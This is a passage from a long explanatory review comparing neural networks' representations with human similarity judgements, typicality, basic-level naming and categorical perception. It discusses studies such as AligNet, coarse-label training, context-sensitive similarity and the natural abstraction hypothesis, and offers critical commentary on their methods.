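The original network picks the dog, while the rescaled one picks the fern, as most people presumably would. A linear probe could detect animals equally well in both networks, so the task measures how prominent a distinction is rather than whether it is present.

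Random guessing picks the odd one out correctly 33% of the time. Because people often disagree about which item is the odd one out, even an ideal model can reach only about 67% on THINGS.

### Three levels of judgement

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, suspected that networks match people better at some levels of the category hierarchy than at others. To test this, they collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Its coarse triplets mix broadly different categories, its fine triplets require subtle distinctions within one category, and its boundary triplets test whether a model detects that an image belongs to a different class from the others.

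The table shows how often networks gave the same answer as the majority of people, before and after a fine-tuning method called AligNet:

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some of the scores are higher than the agreement between people. This can happen because the agreement figure compares one person with the majority of the others, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score higher than most individuals.

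ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, had the lowest coarse score, 36%. Classifiers of this kind did very well on boundary triplets. Neural collapse would produce this combination, because when all class averages are equally far apart, the average for dogs is no closer to the average for fish than to the average for lorries. Levels doesn't test this explanation.

The low coarse scores can be consistent with the theory that networks learn broad distinctions first. In that theory, a distinction is broad if it accounts for a lot of the training data, and dogs and fish look quite different even though both are animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A network can therefore organise images into broad groups that differ from the ones people use.

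Two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks. Learning from language as well as images therefore didn't remove the gap in these models, though newer ones may do better.

### How AligNet works

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for millions of photographs, so Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate them:

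1. They took image vectors from a large SigLIP model and learned a linear map, x′ = Wx + b, that makes the vectors' similarities predict the THINGS judgements. The targets were estimated probabilities for the three possible answers, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty discouraged W from changing the relations between near neighbours.
2. They applied the map to the ImageNet training images and sorted the results into clusters, which roughly correspond to broad categories. They then drew triplets with two images from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.
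3. They fine-tuned other networks to give similar probabilities, with a second penalty for moving the weights far from their original values.

The loss for the last step is

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three answers. If the rescaled network in the lizard example were the teacher and the original one the student, the loss would be 0.64. It would be zero if their probabilities matched.

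The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out THINGS judgements, about 85% of the way from guessing to the limit set by human disagreement. Because the teacher's map is linear, SigLIP's vectors must already have contained most of the distinctions behind these judgements but, like the animal axis in the example, they were not prominent enough to decide the answer.

After fine-tuning, images from the same basic category moved closer together, those from the same superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. Lizards ended up near other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

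On the whole, this training didn't blur fine distinctions, even though every training triplet contrasts two broad clusters. Scores on the fine triplets improved for most networks, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising cat and dog breeds from a single labelled example of each. Across ten datasets and four networks, one-example accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases.

AligNet also improved accuracy on BREEDS when the training and test images came from different subclasses of the same broad class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. Both results suggest that the networks had been relying partly on incidental features such as texture, though the tests don't show which features changed.

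### Eight classes instead of a thousand

AligNet learns from human judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, got closer agreement without using any, by replacing ImageNet's thousand labels with a few very broad ones.

The labels came from applying PCA to the vectors that a pretrained network, such as CLIP, produced for the ImageNet photographs. Each image received a 1 for every component on which it was above the median and a 0 for every other component, so n components give 2ⁿ classes. With three components, for example, an image above the median on only the first and third has the code 101, which is class 5 of the eight classes numbered 0 to 7.

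CLIP's first component separated natural objects from artefacts. The second separated large cats from fruit on branches, a distinction few people would have chosen. Each of the eight classes contained between 94,000 and 221,000 images.

Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from scratch on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes, and others on the original thousand. Most had a design similar to AlexNet, and for these the only difference was the labels. They compared the networks with three kinds of data by RSA:

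- brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes
- recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at photographs of objects
- the similarities between the 1,854 THINGS objects

Networks trained on as few as eight classes fitted the higher visual areas of both species as well as or better than the thousand-class network. Training made little difference in the early visual areas, and an untrained network fitted the macaques' primary visual cortex best.

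The difference was larger for human similarity judgements. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched them more closely than the thousand-class network did, and more closely than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. The advantage over the thousand-class network was statistically significant, and it also appeared in ResNet-50, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Mehta and Bonner didn't test the differences from the pretrained models statistically.

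The result depends on how the coarse labels are chosen. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same median splits to raw pixels, which mostly capture colour and layout, networks trained on the resulting labels matched higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. The labels therefore have to separate images in a way that matters to people. CLIP's components may do this because CLIP learned from captions written by people. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information about an image, but producing these labels required CLIP's extensive earlier training.

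Coarse labels don't have to come from a pretrained network. Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet class to one of the eight, and the researchers checked its choices. A network trained on these labels matched the thousand-class one on the human brain scans and beat it on similarity judgements, although it did slightly worse than the network with CLIP-derived labels. With labels from WordNet, the advantage on similarity judgements appeared only with ten or more classes.

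Coarse training also needed few images. Networks trained on coarse CLIP-derived labels for 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, matched human similarity judgements better than a thousand-class network trained on the full set. Mehta and Bonner ran this experiment only once for each number of classes.

The largest principal components of any trained network might capture broad distinctions, which the smaller components then obscure in RSA. To test this, Mehta and Bonner reduced the thousand-class network's activations to their first few principal components. With three or more components kept, the network still agreed less with human judgements than a coarsely trained network reduced in the same way. Coarse training had therefore changed how the network arranged the images rather than merely removing detail.

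On the brain scans, however, the advantage depended on the measure. When a regression could reweight each network's features to predict the brain responses, the eight-class networks came close to the thousand-class one, but a network needed 32 classes to match it. The thousand-class network's features therefore seem to contain the information needed to predict these responses, but in proportions that lower its RSA score.

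### What the score leaves out

These results don't show that eight classes are enough for human-like vision. RSA favours high-variance features, and the choice of objects gives little weight to comparisons within a category such as living things. THINGS classes 205 of the 1,854 objects as living things, so only 1.2% of the roughly 1.7 million pairs consist of two living things. A network could get every similarity between two animals wrong and lose very little of its overall score.

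Mehta and Bonner's breakdown by category has the same problem. They scored each object separately, and the eight-class network did better than the thousand-class one for 82% of the objects and on average in all ten categories. The largest improvement was for living things. But a gorilla's score, for example, is based on comparisons with all 1,853 other objects, only 204 of which are living things. The improvement could come entirely from placing gorillas further from engines and asparagus, without any change in whether they are closer to monkeys than to frogs.

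The comparison also averages each network's activations over all the photographs of an object, typically about 14. This averaging can exaggerate how distinct the objects are, and it removes differences between examples of the same object, such as two gorillas.

People recognise fine classes, and Mehta and Bonner accept that this must require learning more than a handful of broad distinctions. Their eight-class networks may still contain some finer distinctions, since networks trained on coarse labels can keep subclasses apart when these look different enough. Linear probes for ImageNet's thousand classes would show how much of this finer information remains. Separately, the fine triplets in Levels would test whether the networks arrange similar objects as people do.

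Muttenthaler and colleagues' results are stronger in this respect because they report each level separately. Together, the two studies are good evidence that ordinary training on a thousand classes gives too little weight to the broad relations people care about. Only Levels provides much evidence about fine relations, and on those the fine-tuned networks still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

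### Similarity that depends on context

Both studies give each pair of images a single, fixed similarity, but people's judgements change with what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed similarities grouped the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and picked the dog as the odd one out. With a photograph of a deer as context, people chose the canoe, presumably because the deer drew attention to the horse.

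Born and colleagues let the context image c change the similarity of images i and j:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ.

A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. If A_c leaves the vectors unchanged, the result is the ordinary dot product. In the lizard example, a matrix that multiplies the animal axis by 4 and the texture axis by ¼ gives exactly the rescaled similarities. AligNet's teacher applies a single rescaling to every image, whereas this method can emphasise the animal axis when the context image is a deer and the texture axis when it is a leaf.

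The data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each choice into six triplets, each with the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones. The rejected image counts as the odd one out, and the central image is the context. The table shows how often each model identified it:

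| Network | Unchanged | With one fixed transformation | With a transformation that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57% | 60% | 69% |
| ViT | 39% | 46% | 54% |
| ViT after AligNet | 58% | 59% | 67% |

Context improved on the fixed transformation by 7 to 10 percentage points in every row, but part of that gain comes from how the triplets were made. A person had rejected the odd image because it was less like the central one. A model given the central image therefore has information that determined the answer, while the other models must infer the basis of the comparison. Also, nobody in the original experiment judged whether the two chosen images resembled each other. A simple rule that picked the image least like the context would be a useful baseline.

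Even so, the deer example shows a limit of any fixed table of human similarities. People can judge the same two objects alike in one comparison and different in another, because the level at which they categorise depends partly on the comparison. The THINGS judgements average over many comparisons, since each pair of objects can appear with different third images. A network that matches the average may still group things at the wrong level in a particular case.

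### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Agreement between people and networks also bears on a more general idea, that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same concepts because the world itself favours them. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides this idea into three claims:

1. **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.
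2. **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. **Convergence.** A wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

If all three are true, AI systems will tend to share human concepts, which would make it easier to specify what people want from them.

The similarity data compare two kinds of learner, so they provide evidence mainly about convergence and little about the other two claims. Wentworth proposes testing human-compatibility by simulating a physical system, computing which information about it survives at a distance, and checking whether people recognise the result as a familiar concept. None of the experiments above does anything like this.

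The evidence on convergence is mixed. A linear map was enough to bring SigLIP's vectors most of the way to human judgements, so SigLIP had evidently learned many of the distinctions people use. But networks with different training objectives arranged the same images quite differently, and their arrangements became similar only after the networks learned from AligNet's teacher, which was fitted to human choices. Mehta and Bonner also showed, using pixel labels, that changing the training task can make a representation much less human-like, even with the same photographs and architecture.

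A defender could reply that the hypothesis is about which concepts a learner has, not how much weight it gives them. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) divide the convergence claim further, into the claims that most learners use subsets of a single set of concepts and that this set is roughly discrete, so that one concept doesn't shade into the next. Similarity judgements are a poor test of discreteness, because distances change smoothly as a network gives a feature more or less weight. Lang, Chan and Jenner conclude from other research on neural networks that the evidence for shared features is mixed, because different image networks often develop similar neurons but some features appear in only one network.

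Critics mostly accept that convergence happens but dispute the reason. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes it to similarities between the learners: their senses, environments, limits and goals. In its example, two agents can recolour the squares of a small grid. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the centre black and the border white. The first needs the concept "top half" and the second needs "centre", although they see the same grid. The essay argues that the hypothesis becomes almost trivial if it applies only to learners that are alike in all these respects.

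A defender of the hypothesis commented on the essay that only the environment has to be similar. On this view, capable learners with general abilities should converge even if their goals differ, and the hypothesis is false if they don't. Image classifiers are a weak test of this because their abilities are narrow. The failure of the pixel-labelled networks is therefore evidence against automatic convergence, but not against this version of the hypothesis.

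*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, but the similarity also depends on both having a spine, and squid evolved a different solution. Similarly, networks and people may share a concept only under certain conditions. The essay's main example is the adversarial image, such as a photograph of an apple that a classifier labels a toaster after tiny changes. The classifier's labels match people's on ordinary apples but diverge when someone searches for an image that exploits the difference between their concepts. For one network trained on each picture at several resolutions, changing the label took alterations that made sense to people, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur.

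THINGS and Levels contain only ordinary photographs, so their similarity data don't show whether networks and people agree on other kinds of images. People can't recognise some model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. High agreement on photographs therefore doesn't establish that a network's concept of an animal has the same limits as a person's.

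The similarity scores behind claims of convergence are also in dispute. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that more capable models increasingly represent the world in the same way. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that researchers there re-examined what these scores mean and found a more complex picture.

Another objection concerns the training data. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* (2026) argues that networks converge on the statistics of the world as people record it, with human instruments and at a human scale. The networks in this section learned from photographs that people took and, usually, labels or captions that people wrote. Even the eight handcrafted classes came from distinctions that neuroscientists had already found to be important in the human visual system. The networks could therefore agree with human judgements because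 of the structure of the world or because of how people chose to record it, and comparing them with more human judgements can't show which.

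## Comparison with human typicality, basic-level names and category boundaries

Psychologists have found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others, usually name things at one level of generality, and notice differences across a category boundary more easily than equally large differences within a category. Versions of all three patterns appear in neural networks, but the evidence is uneven. For example, language models can rate typicality fairly well when asked, even though the similarities between their word vectors barely reflect it.

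### The original experiments

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. Her 1975 study covered 552 items in ten categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange a more typical fruit than a squash. They also confirm category membership faster for typical items, such as robins, than for atypical ones, such as penguins. *Prototype theory* explains both effects by assuming that people represent a category by the average of its members and compare each item with that average. In a rival theory, people compare each item with particular examples they remember.

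In Rosch and colleagues' 1976 experiments, people who saw a picture of a dog usually called it a "dog", not an "animal" or a "beagle", and they were fastest at applying such basic-level names. The basic level was also the most general level at which hearing a category's name beforehand helped people recognise a picture. Young children could sort objects into basic categories before they could sort them into broader ones. The usual explanation is that chairs have far more in common than pieces of furniture do, while kitchen chairs have only a little more in common than chairs in general.

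Expertise changes this pattern. In 1991, Tanaka and Taylor found that dog and bird experts used subordinate names more often in their own field than outside it. Within their field, they also confirmed these names about as quickly as basic ones.

*Categorical perception* was first found in research on speech. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues synthesised a series of sounds that changed in equal steps from "ba" to "da". Listeners were better at distinguishing a "ba" from a "da" than two "ba" sounds, even when the physical difference was the same. Later experiments found similar effects with colours, musical intervals and faces. But McMurray argued in 2022 that many of the experiments fail a strict test, in which people must discriminate between stimuli better than their labels alone would predict. The test matters because someone who remembers only the label "ba" or "da" will do well across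 the boundary even if the categories haven't changed how they hear the sounds.

### Typicality and human categories in language models

A network that learns from shared properties can develop graded typicality without being given typicality ratings. Suppose that robins, sparrows and penguins all have feathers and lay eggs, but robins and sparrows fly while penguins swim. In the strongest mode of this table of properties, robins and sparrows have a position of 0.61 and penguins 0.52, because penguins share fewer properties with the others. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as this position.

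Language models show less typicality than this might suggest. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues compared more than 40 models with human data on 1,049 items from three 1970s studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …", recorded its vector at every layer, and sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories.

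Shani and colleagues measured agreement by *adjusted mutual information*, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. The average score across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input vectors, before the model processes context. That is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, which list no value above 0.29 for these vectors.

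In OLMo-7B, tested at 57 points in its training, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 by step 100,000 of 557,000. The layer with the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23 between steps 100,000 and 500,000. This curve shows when the categories formed, but not when any differences in typicality within them appeared.

To compare typicality, the researchers used the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They correlated these similarities with the human ratings, both for the input vectors and for the layer whose clusters best matched human categories:

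| Model | Rosch (1975): input vectors | Rosch (1975): best layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978): input vectors | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978): best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

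Most correlations were below 0.2. Word2vec, which has only one vector per word, did better than most of the newer models, at 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that separated the categories best usually reflected typicality less well than the input vectors did.

The captions to these results describe a slightly different measure, the similarity between an item and the centre of its cluster. They also describe items with high human scores as *less* typical, so agreement should produce negative correlations. The researchers treat positive correlations as agreement, so they presumably reversed one of the scales.

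### Are the models' categories more compressed?

Shani and colleagues argue that language models lose typicality because they compress their categories more than people do. They measure the complexity of a set of clusters in bits:

I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|.

Here |X| is the number of items, |C_c| is the number in cluster c, and the sum covers all clusters. The result is how much information an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, while the same items in four pairs give 3 − 1 = 2 bits because the categories are finer.

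They add this complexity to distortion, their term for the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. A lower total is supposed to mean a more efficient balance between compression and detail. The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

The comparison favours the models' clusters because k-means, the clustering method, searches for the grouping with the least distortion. Almost any other grouping of the same vectors will have more. Suppose four words lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and people group the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Both groupings carry 1 bit, but the distortion is 0.25 for k-means and 25 for the human categories. The models' lower totals therefore show that the human categories differ from the models' clusters, which the first test had already shown. They don't show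 that people preserve more nuance.

### What the typicality test can miss

The correlations may understate the agreement within each category. The smallest correlations marked as statistically significant are about the size expected if the researchers had ranked all of a study's items in a single list. Suppose a model orders the members of ten equally large categories exactly as people do, but every bird is closer to "bird" than any fruit is to "fruit", and so on through the ten. If people's ratings cover the same range in each category, the overall correlation will be only about 0.10. Real categories overlap more than this, and Shani and colleagues also describe weak relationships in plots of single categories, so ranking all the items together probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

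Cosine similarity can also miss typicality that a model represents in another form. Suppose the vectors for "bird", "robin" and "penguin" are (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). "Robin" and "penguin" both have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "bird", but a probe could recover typicality from the second coordinate. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens in transformers.

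A word's vector may also mix several meanings, such as the animal and the sports equipment for "bat". *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) treats this as a serious problem for measuring typicality. Shani and colleagues found a median of two meanings per word in their data, which they think is too few to explain their results.

Models' predictions reflect typicality somewhat better. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability that models gave to the category name in sentences such as "A robin is a bird". These probabilities correlated with Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41, depending on the model, although simple word-sequence statistics could account for a substantial part of this. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological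 Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) also found significant correlations between probability and typicality within nearly all the categories it tested.

Asking a model directly can give much higher correlations. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate items from 1 to 10 in eight categories and five languages. They compared its rankings with how often people named each item when asked for examples of the category. The average correlation was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese examples came from children, which may explain the low figure.

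These scores aren't directly comparable with the cosine correlations, because they come from different human data and are averages over separate categories. The prompt also explained typicality and gave the robin and the penguin as examples. Still, GPT-4o-mini must have had some information about typicality to rank the items this well, whether it learned that from ordinary text or from published ratings.

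Activations can also contain graded information that simple similarity scores miss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the vector from which the model would produce the matching word. They used such vectors to place items within a category on a scale, such as animals by speed or size. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

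These were not typicality ratings, but robins seem typical partly because of their size, flight and song, so a model that represents such properties by degree has much of what it needs to rank birds by typicality. The low cosine correlations therefore show only that the similarity between an item and its category's name tracks typicality weakly. The model may still represent typicality in some other way. Training a linear probe on typicality ratings for some categories and testing it on others would be a better way to find out.

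### Names at the basic level

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models that accept images tend to use basic-level names. They used 28,250 photographs, 50 for each of 565 basic categories, and asked two models to describe the main subject of each "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name. In a second test, they prompted the models to name the relevant kind of expert and answer as one.

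| Model | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 60% | 54% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 52% | 49% |

Both models also used basic names somewhat more often for living things than for other objects, as people do. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired human categorisation behaviour, including the shift with expertise. However, their test statistics are much larger than their counts imply. For Llama's shift with the expert prompt, they report a z value of 77, but the counts imply about 14. A z value of 14 would still be significant if the photographs were independent, but 50 photographs of the same category are not fully independent.

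The percentages are hard to interpret because the scoring method doesn't show whether an answer without the expected word was more specific, more general, a synonym or wrong. The expert prompt also made the models use part of a 30-token limit to introduce themselves, which could have cut off some descriptions before the object's name. In one example, the model introduced itself as a mariner but still used a basic-level name, describing "a black anchor".

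Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about the models' internal features, because a model may answer "dog" while the breed can be read perfectly from its activations. The creators of the photograph collection also chose its categories partly by how often people use their names, so a model that always chose the most common suitable word would appear to prefer the basic level. Asking for as few words as possible adds to this bias, because subordinate names are often compounds such as "sports car", as *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) points out.

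The expert prompt is also a poor stand-in for human expertise. Tanaka and Taylor's experts had spent years learning to distinguish dogs or birds, whereas a prompt leaves the network's weights unchanged. Training a network on finer labels would be a closer comparison. Researchers could then test whether the narrower categories had become easier to tell apart in its activations.

### Why learning to classify stretches a boundary

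Categorical perception gives clearer predictions about a network's activations. Near a boundary, a small change in the input can change the correct answer, so a network benefits from representing such changes clearly. Far from the boundary, the answer stays the same and precision matters less. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, express this as a cost that a network with slightly noisy activations should minimise:

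cost = ½ × average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x).

F_cat(x) measures how quickly the category probabilities change around the input x, and F_code(x) measures how strongly the activations respond to a small change in x. For two categories, F_cat is p′² / [p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of one category and p′ is its rate of change with x.

In their simplest experiment, inputs are single numbers from two overlapping normal distributions, centred on −0.5 and 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The boundary is at zero:

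| Input | Probability of the right-hand category | F_cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.68 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.28 |

Suppose inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common, and the network has a total sensitivity, F_code, of 2 to divide between them. Dividing it equally gives a cost of 1.07. The best division, 1.58 at the boundary and 0.42 away from it, reduces the cost to 0.80. An ideal observer's ability to tell two nearby inputs apart depends on the square root of F_code, so the same small difference is almost twice as easy to detect at the boundary as away from it.

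Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, extended the theory to ordinary multilayer networks trained with cross-entropy. They found that sensitivity generally peaks near the boundary but not exactly on it, unless the categories have the same spread. The theory assumes that categories overlap and that noise is low, as in a very wide layer. It also describes a network adapted to the full distribution of inputs, and a network trained on a limited set of examples may only approximate this.

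### Digits, cats and dogs

To test the prediction on images, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made sequences that gradually changed a handwritten 4 into a 9. They compressed both digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They moved in steps between the two compressed digits so that every intermediate image still looked like handwriting, and measured the cosine distance between the activations for neighbouring images.

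In a network with two hidden layers, the distances were roughly equal along the sequence before training. After the network had learned to recognise digits, they peaked clearly where its answer changed from 4 to 9. In a network with three hidden layers, the average over many such sequences peaked at the boundary in every layer, and the peak was more pronounced in deeper layers.

The second experiment used a deeper network that distinguished photographs of cats and dogs with about 95% accuracy. Each sequence of generated images changed one dog into a cat, then into another cat, then into another dog, and then back into the first dog. Two of the four stages crossed the category boundary, and the other two served as controls.

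The early convolutional layers had no clear peak at the boundaries. They responded most when a dog's tongue appeared, which changed many pixels but not the category. The last convolutional layers still distinguished images within a species but had clear peaks between cats and dogs. In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of a boundary were far apart.

A similar pattern appeared in VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compared distances between images of the same class with distances between images of different classes. In the first layers, training had hardly changed how much these two sets of distances overlapped. Their separation grew with depth and was greatest in the last two hidden layers.

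Unlike Liberman and colleagues' sounds, the generated images may not have changed in equal steps, so a peak in one sequence could partly reflect a large change in the image. Comparisons with untrained networks and averages over many sequences make this unlikely to explain the digit results. The last layer may still hold differences between two dogs, even though distances within a species are small. A probe might recover these differences, as in the experiments on neural collapse.

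### Jumps between numbers

Language models have a similar jump where numbers gain a digit. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The models read the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and Cacioli averaged each number's activations over four sentences.

Cacioli then used RSA to compare the distances between numbers with two predictions. The first is the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds 1 to that difference when the numbers have different digit counts. The logarithms of 9 and 10 differ by 0.11, so the second prediction puts them 1.11 apart, which is further than 4 and 9, which are 0.81 apart under both predictions.

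The prediction with a jump between 9 and 10 fitted better in every middle layer of all six models. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. Moving the jump to 15, where the digit count doesn't change, made the fit worse.

The advantage was several times larger at 100, for numbers from 70 to 130. Cacioli attributes this to a greater change in format, but the method may have contributed. The largest logarithmic distance in this range is 0.62, compared with 1.61 between 4 and 20, so adding 1 changes the prediction much more. A control at 150 had only a small advantage, which confirms that there is a jump at 100, but that jump may or may not be larger than the one at 10.

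Tokenisation isn't the only cause of the jump, because Llama 3 still showed it even though it encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens. The jump also appeared in the base version of Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

There was no comparable jump at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures, about 22°C. Cacioli therefore argues that a change in the input's format is enough to produce categorical perception, without any knowledge of the categories. But "hot" and "cold" have no sharp boundary, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100°C, so minus signs and changes in digit count could have hidden a small effect.

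When Cacioli asked the models to classify the numbers by digit count, only Gemma and Qwen switched answers near 10. Llama, Mistral and Phi did not, although their activations had the jump. Mistral mostly chose an answer by its position in the list of options, and Phi's answers didn't vary with the number. The form of the question may have been the problem, so the result doesn't show that the three models lacked the category.

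Whether the jump is categorical perception depends on what counts as an equal step. The numbers 9 and 10 differ by one, as do 14 and 15, but 10 is also written with one more digit than 9. So the jump could come directly from a visible change in the input, like the early layers' response to the dog's tongue. Liberman and colleagues ruled out this explanation for speech by making the physical steps equal.

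The models' answers seem to reflect the jump. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models had a larger score gap between the two options if the numbers had different digit counts, even among pairs matched for logarithmic distance.

Cacioli also intervened on Llama 3's activations, adding a vector along the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the difference in score by 0.62, about 70 times the effect of a random vector of the same length. At layer 16, where the jump was more prominent, the change was only 0.02. Cacioli concludes that the model uses the distinction mainly in early layers. But the length of the added vector depended on the weights of a probe trained at each layer, and a probe needs smaller weights when the categories are further apart. The added vector may therefore have been shorter in the later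 layers, where the jump was largest.
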